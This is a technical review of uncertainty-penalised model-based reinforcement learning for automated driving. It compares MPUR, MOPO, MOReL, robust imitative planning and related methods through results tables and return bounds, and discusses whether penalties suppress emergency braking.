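where $x$ is the pedal position in tenths. Its slope is 9.3 at full braking and falls to zero at 30%. Gradient descent therefore pushes the pedal back towards the recorded range, most strongly where it is furthest outside. The push is just as strong when a lorry is standing in the lane and full braking is right.

The gradients also run backwards through the rollout, so an action that looks familiar when the car takes it is still penalised if it leads to an unfamiliar scene with high uncertainty two seconds later. Only the policy's weights change during this training. If the forward model's weights could change too, the model could lower the penalty by making its predictions agree across dropout patterns, without learning anything about traffic.

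### Results in replay

Henaff and colleagues tested the policies in replay, on cars from the test set. A run counts as a success if the car reaches the end of the road section without hitting another car or leaving the road. The policies with a ± figure come from three training runs each:

| Method | Latent variable | Mean distance (m) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | | 209.4 | 100% |
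| MPUR | With z-dropout | 171.2 | 74.8 ± 3.0% |
| MPUR | Ordinary | 166.8 | 71.8 ± 1.0% |
| MPUR | None | 162.4 | 69.1 ± 1.6% |
| Expert matching (MPER) | None | 157.4 | 63.7 ± 0.5% |
| Expert matching (MPER) | Ordinary | 70.0 | 4.6 ± 2.1% |
| No action | | 87.3 | 16.2% |
| One-step imitation | | 73.8 | 7.3 ± 4.1% |
| Driving cost without penalty | Ordinary | 17.1 | 0% |
| Driving cost without penalty | None | 11.9 | 0% |

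The two policies trained on the driving cost without a latent variable give the cleanest comparison because, as Henaff and colleagues note, the policies differ only in the penalty. The penalty raises success from 0% to 69.1%. The latent variable and z-dropout together add less than six points. Z-dropout accounts for three of those points, which is no more than the spread between training runs, although the appendix shows a gain of 8.5 points.

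A separate table shows what the policy without the penalty had learned:

| | Predicted driving cost | Uncertainty $U$ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 0.05 | 1081.2 | 0% |
| MPUR | 0.13 | 0.4 | 73.5% |

The forward model predicts lower costs for the policy that never finishes than for MPUR. According to Canziani's notes, the policy learns to make the forward model predict black pictures. A black picture contains neither cars nor lane markings, so both costs are zero. If the table's $U$ is on the normalised scale, the penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ would raise the total to about 541 for this policy and 0.33 for MPUR.

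Expert matching, which the paper calls MPER (Model-Predictive Policy with Expert Regularization), keeps the policy near the data in another way. It replaces the driving cost with the distance between the predicted and the recorded states:

$$\min_\psi\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert\hat s_{t+i}-s_{t+i}\rVert$$

Expert matching is still imitation, but the policy has to follow the human driver through a whole rollout and learns to correct its own deviations. With the same recordings, it succeeded in 63.7% of runs, compared with 7.3% for one-step imitation. Adding the latent variable reduced expert matching's success rate to 4.6%. The leak is a likely reason. Expert matching draws the variable from the posterior, so the model can reproduce the recorded turn even if the policy never steers.

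Expert matching measures no uncertainty, yet it comes within six points of MPUR when neither has a latent variable, which makes the results harder to interpret. Perhaps any term that keeps the policy close to normal driving would prevent most of the failures. A simple penalty on large actions would have tested this, but none of the compared policies had one. MPUR has a practical advantage over expert matching because it needs only recordings that show how traffic moves, not a good driver to copy.

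Longer rollouts greatly improved both methods. The forward model was trained on rollouts of 20 steps, or two seconds. In the opening motorway example, a rollout of that length ends before the collision, but the gap shrinks from 30 m to 24 m and the proximity cost rises. *When to Trust Your Model* found that short rollouts gave better policies, but its agent had no uncertainty penalty and kept collecting data. In MPUR, a longer rollout also lets the penalty act on drift that builds up slowly.

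Training runs that score about the same can still produce policies that drive very differently. Sobal and colleagues trained three policies with the 2019 method from different random starts, then gave them the same 1,000 scenes. They scaled the actions so that the standard deviation over all scenes and policies was 1. Within a scene, the three policies' accelerations had an average standard deviation of 1.08, so they differed about as much as accelerations in unrelated scenes. Evidently, even after the penalty rules out unfamiliar actions, a policy still has many others to choose from.

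The highest success rate, 82.0%, is for a trained policy available on the researchers' own code page, *pytorch-PPUU*. The released training script includes optional cost terms that are not in the 2019 paper, for leaving the road and for the actions themselves. These may explain part of the improvement.

### Traffic that reacts

Even the best of these policies fails in almost a fifth of replays, far too often for a real road. But replay can penalise cautious driving, because the other cars never react to what the policy does.

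Sobal and colleagues measured how much this matters by letting learned policies drive all the other cars. In one version the traffic used the 2019 method, and in the other it used their improved policy. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed:

| Tested method | Replay | Traffic with improved policy | Traffic with 2019 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 method | 25.2 ± 3.0 | 9.5 ± 1.0 | 5.7 ± 2.6 |
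| Same, as given in the appendix | 25.2 ± 3.0 | 7.3 ± 2.1 | 4.8 ± 2.3 |
| 2019 method with off-road cost | 25.4 ± 1.6 | 2.1 ± 0.8 | 3.3 ± 0.2 |
| Improved policy | 15.1 ± 1.9 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |
| Search, traffic model reacts to the car | 25.4 ± 1.4 | 4.2 ± 1.1 | 3.3 ± 0.9 |
| Search, traffic model ignores the car | 13.2 ± 1.2 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.6 |

The objection to replay is largely right. The 2019 method crashes in 25.2% of replays but in only 5.7–9.5% of runs where the other cars react. The paper's appendix lists slightly lower rates for the same method, 4.8–7.3%, with no explanation. Real traffic could differ from both the replays and the reactive runs, since human drivers vary more than copies of one learned policy.

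The improved policy no longer relies on a network to predict the car's own motion. It uses known equations with a time step $\Delta t$ of 0.1 seconds:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+v_t\,u^x_t\,\Delta t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+v_t\,u^y_t\,\Delta t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t\,\Delta t$$

Here $(u^x_t,u^y_t)$ is the direction of travel, which a fourth equation updates according to the steering. A car at 25 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² moves 2.5 m in the first step and slows to 24.7 m/s. The network receives the resulting position and velocity and predicts only the surroundings.

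These equations can't produce arbitrary predictions for unfamiliar actions, so the policy has fewer errors to exploit. However, they assume that the car carries out every command exactly. If the policy commands braking at 12 m/s², the equations predict that deceleration even on a road where the tyres allow only 6.9 m/s².

Some of the improvement comes from a simpler change, a cost that Sobal and colleagues added for leaving the road. The 2019 cost treated driving off the motorway as no worse than crossing a lane marking. In reacting traffic, the off-road cost alone reduced the old method's failures to 2.1–3.3%. The improved policy also includes this cost, so the equations account for the remaining drop to about 1%. The off-road cost made no difference in replay, so the drop there from 25.4% to 15.1% is better evidence for the equations.

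The two search methods in the table choose actions while driving and don't use the uncertainty penalty. Sobal and colleagues left it out of the first because it made each search step impractically slow. Even without the penalty, that search took 1.16 seconds per simulation step, while a trained policy needed 1.2 milliseconds. A penalty that needs many passes through a large network is much more practical to compute during training than while driving.

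The first search failed about as often in replay as the 2019 policy with its penalty. One possible reason is that the known equations had already removed the worst errors. Another is that each search makes only 11 small improvements to a plan that starts with no action, so it may not search far enough to find the forward model's mistakes.

The second search avoids giving its network unfamiliar actions by always having it predict how traffic would develop if the car held its speed and direction. The search then moves the car through this fixed forecast. The network therefore can't predict that another driver will make room for the car, which matters in a merge, so Sobal and colleagues limit the length of the rollouts. This search was the only method in their comparison that coped with a car ahead braking suddenly.

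### Later methods with the same penalty

*MOPO* (2020) brought the penalty into reinforcement learning from fixed data. It subtracts the uncertainty $u$ from the reward $\hat r$ that the model predicts:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the lower reward. This requires only the penalty's value, so no gradient has to pass through the forward model. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists this approach among current ways to handle epistemic uncertainty.

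MOPO tested two measures of uncertainty, the disagreement between the models in an ensemble and the variance that those models predict. Penalising either one worked much better than using no penalty. They were about equally good on standard benchmarks, but the predicted variance was better on tasks that took the policy outside the training data. This seems to contradict the rule that only epistemic uncertainty should count. In traffic, however, a model should predict a high variance for every merge, no matter how many merges the recordings contain, so the advantage may not carry over to driving.

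The most direct recent check of the penalty comes from research on legged robots. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, combined the penalty with a world model for robots that learn from existing data. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced their training with a four-legged robot and several values of $\lambda$, then compared the reward predicted by the world model with the reward in a physics simulator.

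Without the penalty, the policy got a higher predicted reward but visited more uncertain states. A larger $\lambda$ lowered the predicted reward and brought it closer to the simulator's. The 0.05 and 0.13 in the driving table show the same pattern. A developer therefore can't choose $\lambda$ by the predicted reward, because that would always favour no penalty.

For automated driving, *UMBRELLA* (2021) combines uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning from fixed data with planning. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026) applies the penalty to several cooperating automated cars that share the road with human drivers. The method uses an ensemble to estimate uncertainty at every step of a rollout, and ends the rollout early when the uncertainty gets too high so that the policy doesn't learn from the least reliable forecasts.

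Henaff himself worked on a version without a forward model, disagreement-regularised imitation learning, published with Brantley and Sun in 2020. It trains several imitation policies on the same demonstrations and gives the learner a cost where they disagree. Later variants include *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)* (2024) and *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026). The 2026 paper trains five policies on random resamples of the demonstrations and calculates the covariance $\Sigma(s)$ of the actions they propose. The disagreement for an action $a$ is

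$$a^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma(s)\,a$$

The learner gets a reward of +1 when the policies agree and −1 when they disagree. The formula for disagreement multiplies the variance of the policies' proposed actions by the square of the learner's action. If the proposed accelerations have a variance of 4, braking at 3 m/s² gives a disagreement of $9\times4=36$, while an action of zero gives 0 however much the policies disagree. Where zero means holding speed and direction, doing so always counts as safe, which would matter on a motorway.

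Rewarding ensemble disagreement instead of penalising it encourages exploration. *InDRiVE* (2025) rewards a driving agent for reaching states where an ensemble disagrees, much as Liu and colleagues do, so that the agent collects the data its world model lacks. This suits a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

Sobal and LeCun have since studied planning without a trained policy. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025), Sobal, Zhang and colleagues trained a forward model on recorded movements of a point through simple mazes, then used it to search for actions at every step. This method did better than five others on maze layouts that were not in the data. In a test with two rooms, it reached the goal in 79.6% of runs after training on good data, but in only 34.4% when no recorded path went through the door between the rooms. Four of the other methods fell further, from 86–96%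 to 8–26%. The fifth, which learns how many steps apart two states are, succeeded every time with either dataset.

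## Other ways to plan cautiously

Instead of penalizing disagreement between models, a planner can average the models' scores, use only the lowest score, or rule out plans on which the models disagree too much. These rules can choose different plans from the same scores. Research on reinforcement learning from fixed data has produced guarantees for cautious planning, as well as evidence that some of the benefit credited to uncertainty comes from something else.

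### Four rules and one choice

Suppose three models have learned from recordings how people drive. Each gives a planned trajectory a log-likelihood, the logarithm of how probable it is, under that model, that a human driver would take it. Scores closer to zero are better here. Plan A gets −1, −2 and −8, and plan C gets −4, −4 and −5:

| Rule | Plan A | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −3.67 | −4.33 | A |
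| Worst case | −8 | −5 | C |
| Average minus half the variance | −8.44 | −4.44 | C |
| Forbid plans with a variance above 1 | forbidden (9.56) | allowed (0.22) | C |

The average picks A because two good scores outweigh one terrible one. Averaging logarithms is still more cautious than averaging probabilities. A beats C by a factor of almost twelve on average probability, but by only a factor of two on average log-likelihood. If the third model scored A at −11 instead of −8, the average would also pick C.

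The other rules depend on settings that someone has to choose. With the penalty, the planner picks C for any weight above about 0.07. A variance limit of 10 instead of 1 would allow both plans, and a planner that then compared averages would pick A.

A variance penalty can also reject a plan because one model scores it much higher than the others do. Suppose three models give plan B scores of −0.5, −4 and −4.5. Every model scores B at least as high as C, and B has the better average and worst-case scores. But B's variance is 3.17, so its penalised score is −4.58 and C wins with −4.44. Ranking plans by their worst score can't produce this error, but it relies on a single model, so one badly trained network in a large ensemble can rule out every sensible plan. A softer version averages each plan's few lowest scores.

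### Robust imitative planning

Two of these rules have been through driving tests. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, introduced robust imitative planning (RIP), in which an ensemble of imitation models scores whole trajectories. With the worst-case rule, the car follows

$$y^*=\arg\max_y\ \min_k\ \big[\log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(\mathcal G\mid y)\big]$$

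where $x$ is what the car observes, $y$ is a trajectory and $q_k$ is the $k$-th model. The last term rewards trajectories that end near the goal $\mathcal G$. The averaging version replaces the minimum with the mean over the models.

Unlike MPUR, RIP has no forward model and no driving cost. RIP rates a plan highly if a human driver would probably have chosen it. In an unfamiliar scene, one of its models may give a high score to a trajectory that leads off the road, and the search will find it. The worst-case rule accepts such a trajectory only if all the other models make a similar mistake.

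The planner searches for a trajectory while the car is driving. It starts from an initial trajectory and improves it by following the gradient of the combined score. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from a library of 64 typical trajectories. This was 20 times faster and did no worse in familiar scenes, but it did noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, perhaps because none of the 64 fitted the road.

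On 2,073 nuScenes scenes from Boston, the displacement errors in metres were:

| Rule | ADE, top forecast | ADE, best of five | FDE, top forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 3.64 | 2.48 | 8.22 |
| Best case | 3.53 | 2.37 | 7.92 |
| Average | 3.39 | 2.33 | 7.62 |
| Worst case | 3.29 | 2.28 | 7.45 |

The worst-case rule reduces the error of the top forecast by about 10%. The best-case rule, which uses the highest of the scores and is the opposite of cautious, achieves almost a third of that reduction, so some of the gain seems to come from using several models rather than from caution. Filos and colleagues also note that they had no control over how the data were split, so these figures measure performance on new scenes but not necessarily on unfamiliar kinds of scene.

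### Tests on unfamiliar roads

To test unfamiliar roads directly, they built CARNOVEL, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator. All models learned from the simulator's autopilot in one town, then drove in places with features that the town lacked. Each route had ten trials, and a run succeeded if the car reached its destination without an infraction:

| Rule | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
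|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% | 47% | 70% | 20% |
| Best case | 69% | 51% | 75% | 6% |
| Average | 84% | 65% | 98% | 38% |
| Worst case | 87% | 63% | 88% | 42% |

Both cautious rules beat the single model in every setting. The test was closed-loop driving, so this result means more than a lower displacement error would. Neither rule is clearly better. The worst-case rule did better on turns and roundabouts, and the averaging rule did better on hills and in the busy town, but most of these differences are smaller than the standard errors, which reach 23 points. Most of the benefit came from combining several models, and planning for the worst case added little.

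The success rates also leave out some poor driving. On the unusual turns, the averaging rule had more infractions per kilometre than the single model (7.86 against 5.56 on the paper's scale), although both figures are very uncertain. At roundabouts, even the better rule failed in more than half of the runs.

Filos and colleagues define the recovery score as the share of successful manoeuvres in scenes where methods without uncertainty fail. They also tested whether uncertainty could warn of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and measured the uncertainty four seconds before it, when a car at 25 m/s would still have 100 m to travel. RIP's uncertainty is the variance of the models' log-likelihoods for the chosen plan, which would be 9.56 for plan A and 0.22 for plan C. This variance gave a useful warning of crashes, but the single model's own log-likelihood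 did not. On the Shifts dataset, however, De Vita and colleagues found RIP's scores hardly better than guessing.

An adaptive version, AdaRIP, sends a request to an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from validation data and corresponds to a chosen rate of missed warnings. The expert demonstrates what to do, and the models learn from the demonstration during the drive. On the CARNOVEL tasks where RIP did worst, success rose with the number of demonstrations.

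AdaRIP resembles DAgger, except that the expert has to act only when the models disagree. In the tests the expert was CARLA's autopilot, which can respond immediately, whereas a person in a car first has to notice the request and understand the scene. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP learns inefficiently and can forget what it learned earlier.

### A lower bound on the true return

RIP comes with no guarantee about how well the car will drive. *MOPO*, which subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted reward, guarantees a lower bound on the policy's true return. The return is the total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

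Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in reality and $\hat\eta(\pi)$ its return in the forward model. Let $V(s)$ be the true return from state $s$ onwards. The effect of one wrong prediction is

$$G(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat T}[V(s')]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim T}[V(s')]$$

where $\hat T$ is the forward model and $T$ is reality. This is how much better the next state looks in the model than it really is.

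Now imagine a drive that follows the model for the first $j$ steps and reality after that. For $j=0$ the expected return is $\eta(\pi)$, and as $j$ grows it approaches $\hat\eta(\pi)$. Moving the switch from step $j$ to step $j+1$ changes only one prediction, so the return changes by $\gamma^{j+1}$ times the average $G$ at that step. Adding up all the changes gives

$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\gamma\,\bar{\mathbb E}\big[G(s,a)\big]$$

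where $\bar{\mathbb E}$ is the expected discounted sum over a rollout in the forward model.

Nobody knows $V$, but if each reward lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, then $V$ can't exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size. Therefore

$$|G(s,a)|\le\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D(s,a)$$

where $D$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the possible next states. Suppose an uncertainty estimate $u$ is at least as large as $D$ for every state and action. With $\lambda=\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, it follows that

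$$\eta(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar{\mathbb E}\big[r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)\big]=\tilde\eta(\pi)$$

The right-hand side is the penalised return, which can be calculated during training using only the forward model. A policy can't score well on it by exploiting the model's errors.

A second result limits what caution costs. If $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along a policy's rollouts, the best penalised policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

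$$\eta(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \eta(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

One $\lambda\epsilon_u$ is the penalty, and the other allows for the model underestimating $\pi$ by the same amount. If $\pi$ is the policy of the recorded drivers, $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ should be small, so the learned policy should be at least nearly as good as theirs. But if $\pi$ is an excellent policy that depends on actions with high uncertainty, the learned policy may be much worse than $\pi$.

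### What the bound assumes

The bound requires $u$ to be at least as large as the model's error everywhere, including for actions that nobody recorded. A developer can't check this without trying those actions. The three braking networks trained with weight decay would violate this requirement, because their predictions agree on a deceleration that the tyres can't achieve.

In practice, *MOPO* estimates model error with the largest standard deviation that any model in its ensemble predicts. It states that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee and treats $\lambda$ as a setting to be tuned. The theoretical value of $\lambda$, which is 9 for $\gamma=0.9$ and $r_{\max}=1$, would often be too strict to be useful. If a model predicts a 30% chance that the leader will brake and the true chance is 40%, $D$ is 0.2 and the penalty is 1.8, almost twice the largest possible reward for the step.

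A policy trained with a tuned penalty weight can still go well beyond its data. In one of *MOPO*'s tests, the data came from a simulated two-legged runner learning to run, and the new task was to jump while running. The policy reached a return of 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded attempt and 2,971 for a similar method without the penalty.

### Forbidding uncertain regions

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides all state-action pairs into known ones, where the forward model's error is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$, and unknown ones. If the policy reaches an unknown pair in a rollout, the model sends it to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a large negative reward at every step.

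Since a developer can't guarantee an error without knowing the true dynamics, the working version uses disagreement. It trains four networks and calculates the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

An action counts as unknown if the largest difference between the networks' predictions is above a threshold. For the braking networks with $c=0$, −1 and −2, that difference is 4 m/s² at half braking and 14 m/s² at full braking. A threshold of 5 m/s² would therefore allow half braking and forbid full braking, however badly the car needed to stop.

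The guarantee has the same form as *MOPO*'s. If the starting states are known, a policy's return in the pessimistic model can exceed its true return by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The square in the denominator makes this demanding. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, returns lie between −100 and 100. An error of $\alpha=0.01$ then allows an excess of 198, so the bound says almost nothing. It becomes useful at $\alpha=0.0001$, where the excess is about 2.

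The price of the forbidden region depends on how soon the best policy would have to enter it. If that happens after $T$ steps, the bound on the loss contains the term

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{T}$$

For the same values, this is about 164 if the best policy takes an unknown action after 20 steps, but only 1.3 if it takes one after 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no method that uses only fixed data can do much better in the worst case.

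A soft penalty allows a few uncertain steps if they lead to a large enough reward, while MOReL ends the rollout at the first uncertain step. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that the two methods otherwise work similarly.

Benchmark results don't clearly show which rule is better. D4RL is a public collection of recorded movements of simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Kidambi and colleagues report an average of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO on twelve of its datasets. But *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* by Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) lists 70.3 for MOPO on twelve D4RL datasets of the same types. Changes to the data or the implementation evidently shifted MOPO's score by more than the gap between MOReL and MOPO in the first comparison.

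The reward given after a rollout crosses the line also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a rollout when it enters a forbidden region and gives it zero reward from then on, instead of a large negative one. This deters a robot that earns positive rewards for moving, because entering the region ends those rewards. But if the planner minimizes a driving cost whose best possible value is zero, the same rule would encourage it to enter the forbidden region, where every later step would get the best possible score.

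### Failure with a perfect forward model

If model errors were the whole problem, a perfect forward model would solve it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. All the uncertainty penalties then become zero, and methods that differ only in their penalty become the same method. The table shows the scores of MOBILE, at the time a leading method with a penalty, and of RAVL, an alternative that Sims and colleagues propose:

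| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

A perfect model made most of the results far worse. The cause lies in how these methods estimate rewards beyond the end of a rollout. They train a value network $Q$, which estimates the total future reward after an action, with the update

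$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

Each estimate thus relies on the estimate for the next state $s'$. Rollouts start from recorded states and stop after a few steps to keep model errors from building up. Some states are so far from the recordings that a rollout can reach them only in its last step. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. The policy never takes an action from such a state, so training uses the state's estimated value but never corrects it.

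Suppose one of these states is a car standing sideways across two lanes. Its true value is 10, but the network outputs 50. With $\gamma=0.99$ and no reward on the way, the state before it gets a value of 49.5 and the one before that 49.0. The policy learns to steer towards the sideways position because it has the highest estimate. More rollouts don't help, since they all stop when they reach that position.

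Two further results support this explanation. In the benchmark runs, only rewards of around $10^8$ could have justified the value estimates, but the learned model's rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones, so inflated rewards don't explain the estimates. In a simple two-dimensional task with perfect dynamics, correcting the values only at edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states used, was enough to make training succeed.

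RAVL applies the worst-case rule to values instead of dynamics. It trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate for the next state. The networks disagree most at edge-of-reach states, where they have not been trained. Sims and colleagues found that the older uncertainty penalties tend to be high at the same states, because states far from the data are hard to predict and hard to reach. The penalties may therefore have worked largely by keeping the policy away from states where the value networks are untrained.

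### How far the objection reaches

Short rollouts are unnecessary with a perfect forward model, so the failure in the table would not occur if developers lengthened rollouts as their models improved. But the experiment does show an important gap in MOPO's theory, whose lower bound assumes that rollouts run to the end. In practice, the method stops them early and relies on a learned value.

Sims and colleagues say that forward models for the D4RL robots are very accurate, which leaves edge-of-reach states as the main problem. Driving models are inaccurate for rare actions, so model errors could matter much more on a road. RAVL alone does not protect against these errors, but a developer could combine it with an uncertainty penalty.

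The objection also doesn't apply to methods without a learned value function, such as MPUR and RIP. MPUR adds up only the predicted costs within a rollout, so edge-of-reach states can't explain why the penalty helped it so much.

### Averaging with long rollouts

Ni and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the edge-of-reach problem. Their method, NEUBAY, averages over 100 models without a penalty and makes the rollouts very long. Each rollout uses one model drawn from the ensemble. After $H$ steps, the estimated return is

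$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^H Q$$

so the unreliable value $Q$ has a weight of $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma=0.99$ the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.13 after 200 and below 0.01 after 500.

NEUBAY still uses disagreement to decide when to stop. A rollout ends once the models disagree more than they do on a chosen share $\zeta$ of the recorded data, but the policy receives no punishment for getting there. The average scores on the twelve D4RL datasets changed as follows:

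| Penalty weight | Score | Share $\zeta$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 100% | 80.1 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 99.9% | 69.6 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 99% | 45.1 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 90% | 22.5 |
| 5 | 57.4 | | |

A light penalty makes no difference on average, and a heavy one does harm. Stopping rollouts early does even more harm. With $\zeta$ at 90%, one in ten recorded steps would end a rollout, so rollouts are short and the value estimates become far too high, as Sims and colleagues would predict.

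The strongest cautious method in the comparison scored 83.6, so averaging is competitive but not better overall. Averaging does have an advantage when the data are poor. In a simple example, Ni and colleagues let an agent choose 100 times between a familiar option that gives a reward half the time and one that isn't in the data. A strong penalty makes the agent choose the familiar option every time, for an expected 50 rewards. Suppose an averaging agent tries the unfamiliar option ten times and then sticks with the better of the two. If the unfamiliar option gives a reward 90% of the time, the agent collects about 90 rewards, which is 40 more than under the penalty. If it gives a reward only 10% of the time, the agent still collects about 46, a loss of four.

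On a motorway, a single bad trial can be a crash, and an averaging agent accounts for that only if at least some of its models predict the crash. Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, did best on low-quality data and on data with moderate variety, but ranked among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets with decent behaviour and little variety. On one of these 15, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Motorway recordings seem closest to these datasets, since nearly everyone in them drives sensibly and brakes gently. Ni and colleagues also tuned NEUBAY's settings by testing policies in the true environment, which a developer of driving policies would want to avoid.

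Penalised methods have the same tuning problem. On a four-legged robot, Li and colleagues found that weights up to 0.5 still let the policy exploit errors in the world model, while a weight of 1.0 kept the uncertainty under control as the predicted reward rose. In Ni and colleagues' tests, a weight of 1.0 was too high. The two penalties have different scales, so a weight that suits one may not suit the other, or a car.

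A better world model doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy either. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* trained a world model whose forecasts stayed coherent for 160 steps, while the forecasts of a model trained on fixed eight-step rollouts collapsed. The policies trained in the two models showed no clear difference.

### Discarding rollouts in driving

The recent driving method of Liu and colleagues comes closest to forbidding uncertain regions. Their agent marks step $t$ of a rollout as risky if its uncertainty satisfies

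$$u_t>\mu_t+\beta\,\sigma_t$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation at that step and $\beta$ sets the sensitivity. Later steps are normally more uncertain, so they have a higher limit. The agent discards the whole rollout if the share of risky steps reaches a second threshold. With a threshold of 30%, for example, a rollout of 15 steps could contain four risky ones but not five.

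Discarding a rollout is milder than sending the policy to HALT. The policy can't learn to exploit the errors in that rollout, but it doesn't learn to avoid the states where they occur either. Its exploration reward even encourages it to visit those states, which makes sense only because the policy can collect new data.

On the CARLA motorway, this agent's average brake setting was 0.42%, compared with 1.29% for DreamerV3. The agent may have driven more smoothly, or it may have learned too little about braking, and the published averages don't distinguish between the two.

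The method in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* collects no new data, so its combination of a penalty and early stopping is closer to what a developer with only recordings could use. However, stopping rollouts early can create edge-of-reach states if training also relies on a learned value. An uncertainty penalty reduces that problem only where the forward models disagree.

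## Rare actions that are needed in an emergency

A policy that learns to avoid uncertain actions may also learn to avoid full braking, which is occasionally the only way to prevent a crash. Drivers seldom brake that hard, so the recordings contain few examples of what happens next. Whether an uncertainty penalty discourages full braking depends on how well the forward model can predict the outcome, not directly on how rare or dangerous full braking is.

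### Rare, unfamiliar and dangerous

An action is rare if drivers in the recordings seldom take it in that kind of scene. It is unfamiliar if the forward model has high epistemic uncertainty about its outcome, and dangerous if the outcome in real traffic is likely to be bad. These properties can occur separately:

| Action | Rare | Unfamiliar | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following 10 m behind another car at 25 m/s | No | No | Yes |
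| Making a U-turn at a quiet junction, with a large dataset | Yes | No | No |
| Braking fully for a stopped lorry, with nobody close behind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swerving onto the hard shoulder at 25 m/s | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An uncertainty penalty should respond only to unfamiliarity. It does not discourage tailgating, so the driving cost has to. It also should not penalize the U-turn just for being rare, because a rare action can still have plenty of data. An action that drivers take once in a thousand moments would appear about 48,000 times in the UniTraj collection.

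Full braking and the swerve can get the same penalty, although the car should brake fully and avoid the swerve. The policy can then distinguish them only by their predicted driving costs, which are least reliable for unfamiliar actions.

How rare an action is also depends on the scene. Holding speed is the most common action on a motorway, but hardly any recordings show a driver holding speed while approaching a flooded lane.

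### Why a penalty could prevent braking

The case against the penalty is that it discourages actions with little data, including emergency manoeuvres when they are needed.

Suppose carrying on has a predicted cost of 0.9 and full braking a driving cost of 0.2. Let $u$ be the excess uncertainty of full braking, in standard deviations above the average on the training data. With MPUR's weight of $\lambda=0.5$, the policy brakes only if

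$$0.2+0.5\,u<0.9,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u<1.4$$

At an excess of 1.0, braking has a total cost of 0.7 and the policy brakes. At an excess of 2.0, the total cost of braking rises to 1.2, so the policy carries on without braking, even though the model predicts that braking would be much safer.

This calculation assumes that carrying on is no more uncertain than average. But if carrying on leads to a crash, that outcome may be unfamiliar too, since recordings of ordinary traffic contain hardly any crashes. If carrying on has an excess of 1.0, its total rises to 1.4, and the policy brakes as long as braking has an excess of up to 2.4. However, the rollout has to be long enough to reach the unfamiliar part, and MPUR's rollouts last only two seconds.

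MPUR's penalty is also zero for any action with average or lower uncertainty, so it doesn't penalize rare actions that the model predicts well, such as the U-turn. It does penalize an action whose uncertainty is two standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation depends on the recordings. If it were half as large, the same uncertainty would be four standard deviations above the average, so recordings of very uniform traffic could increase the penalty on full braking.

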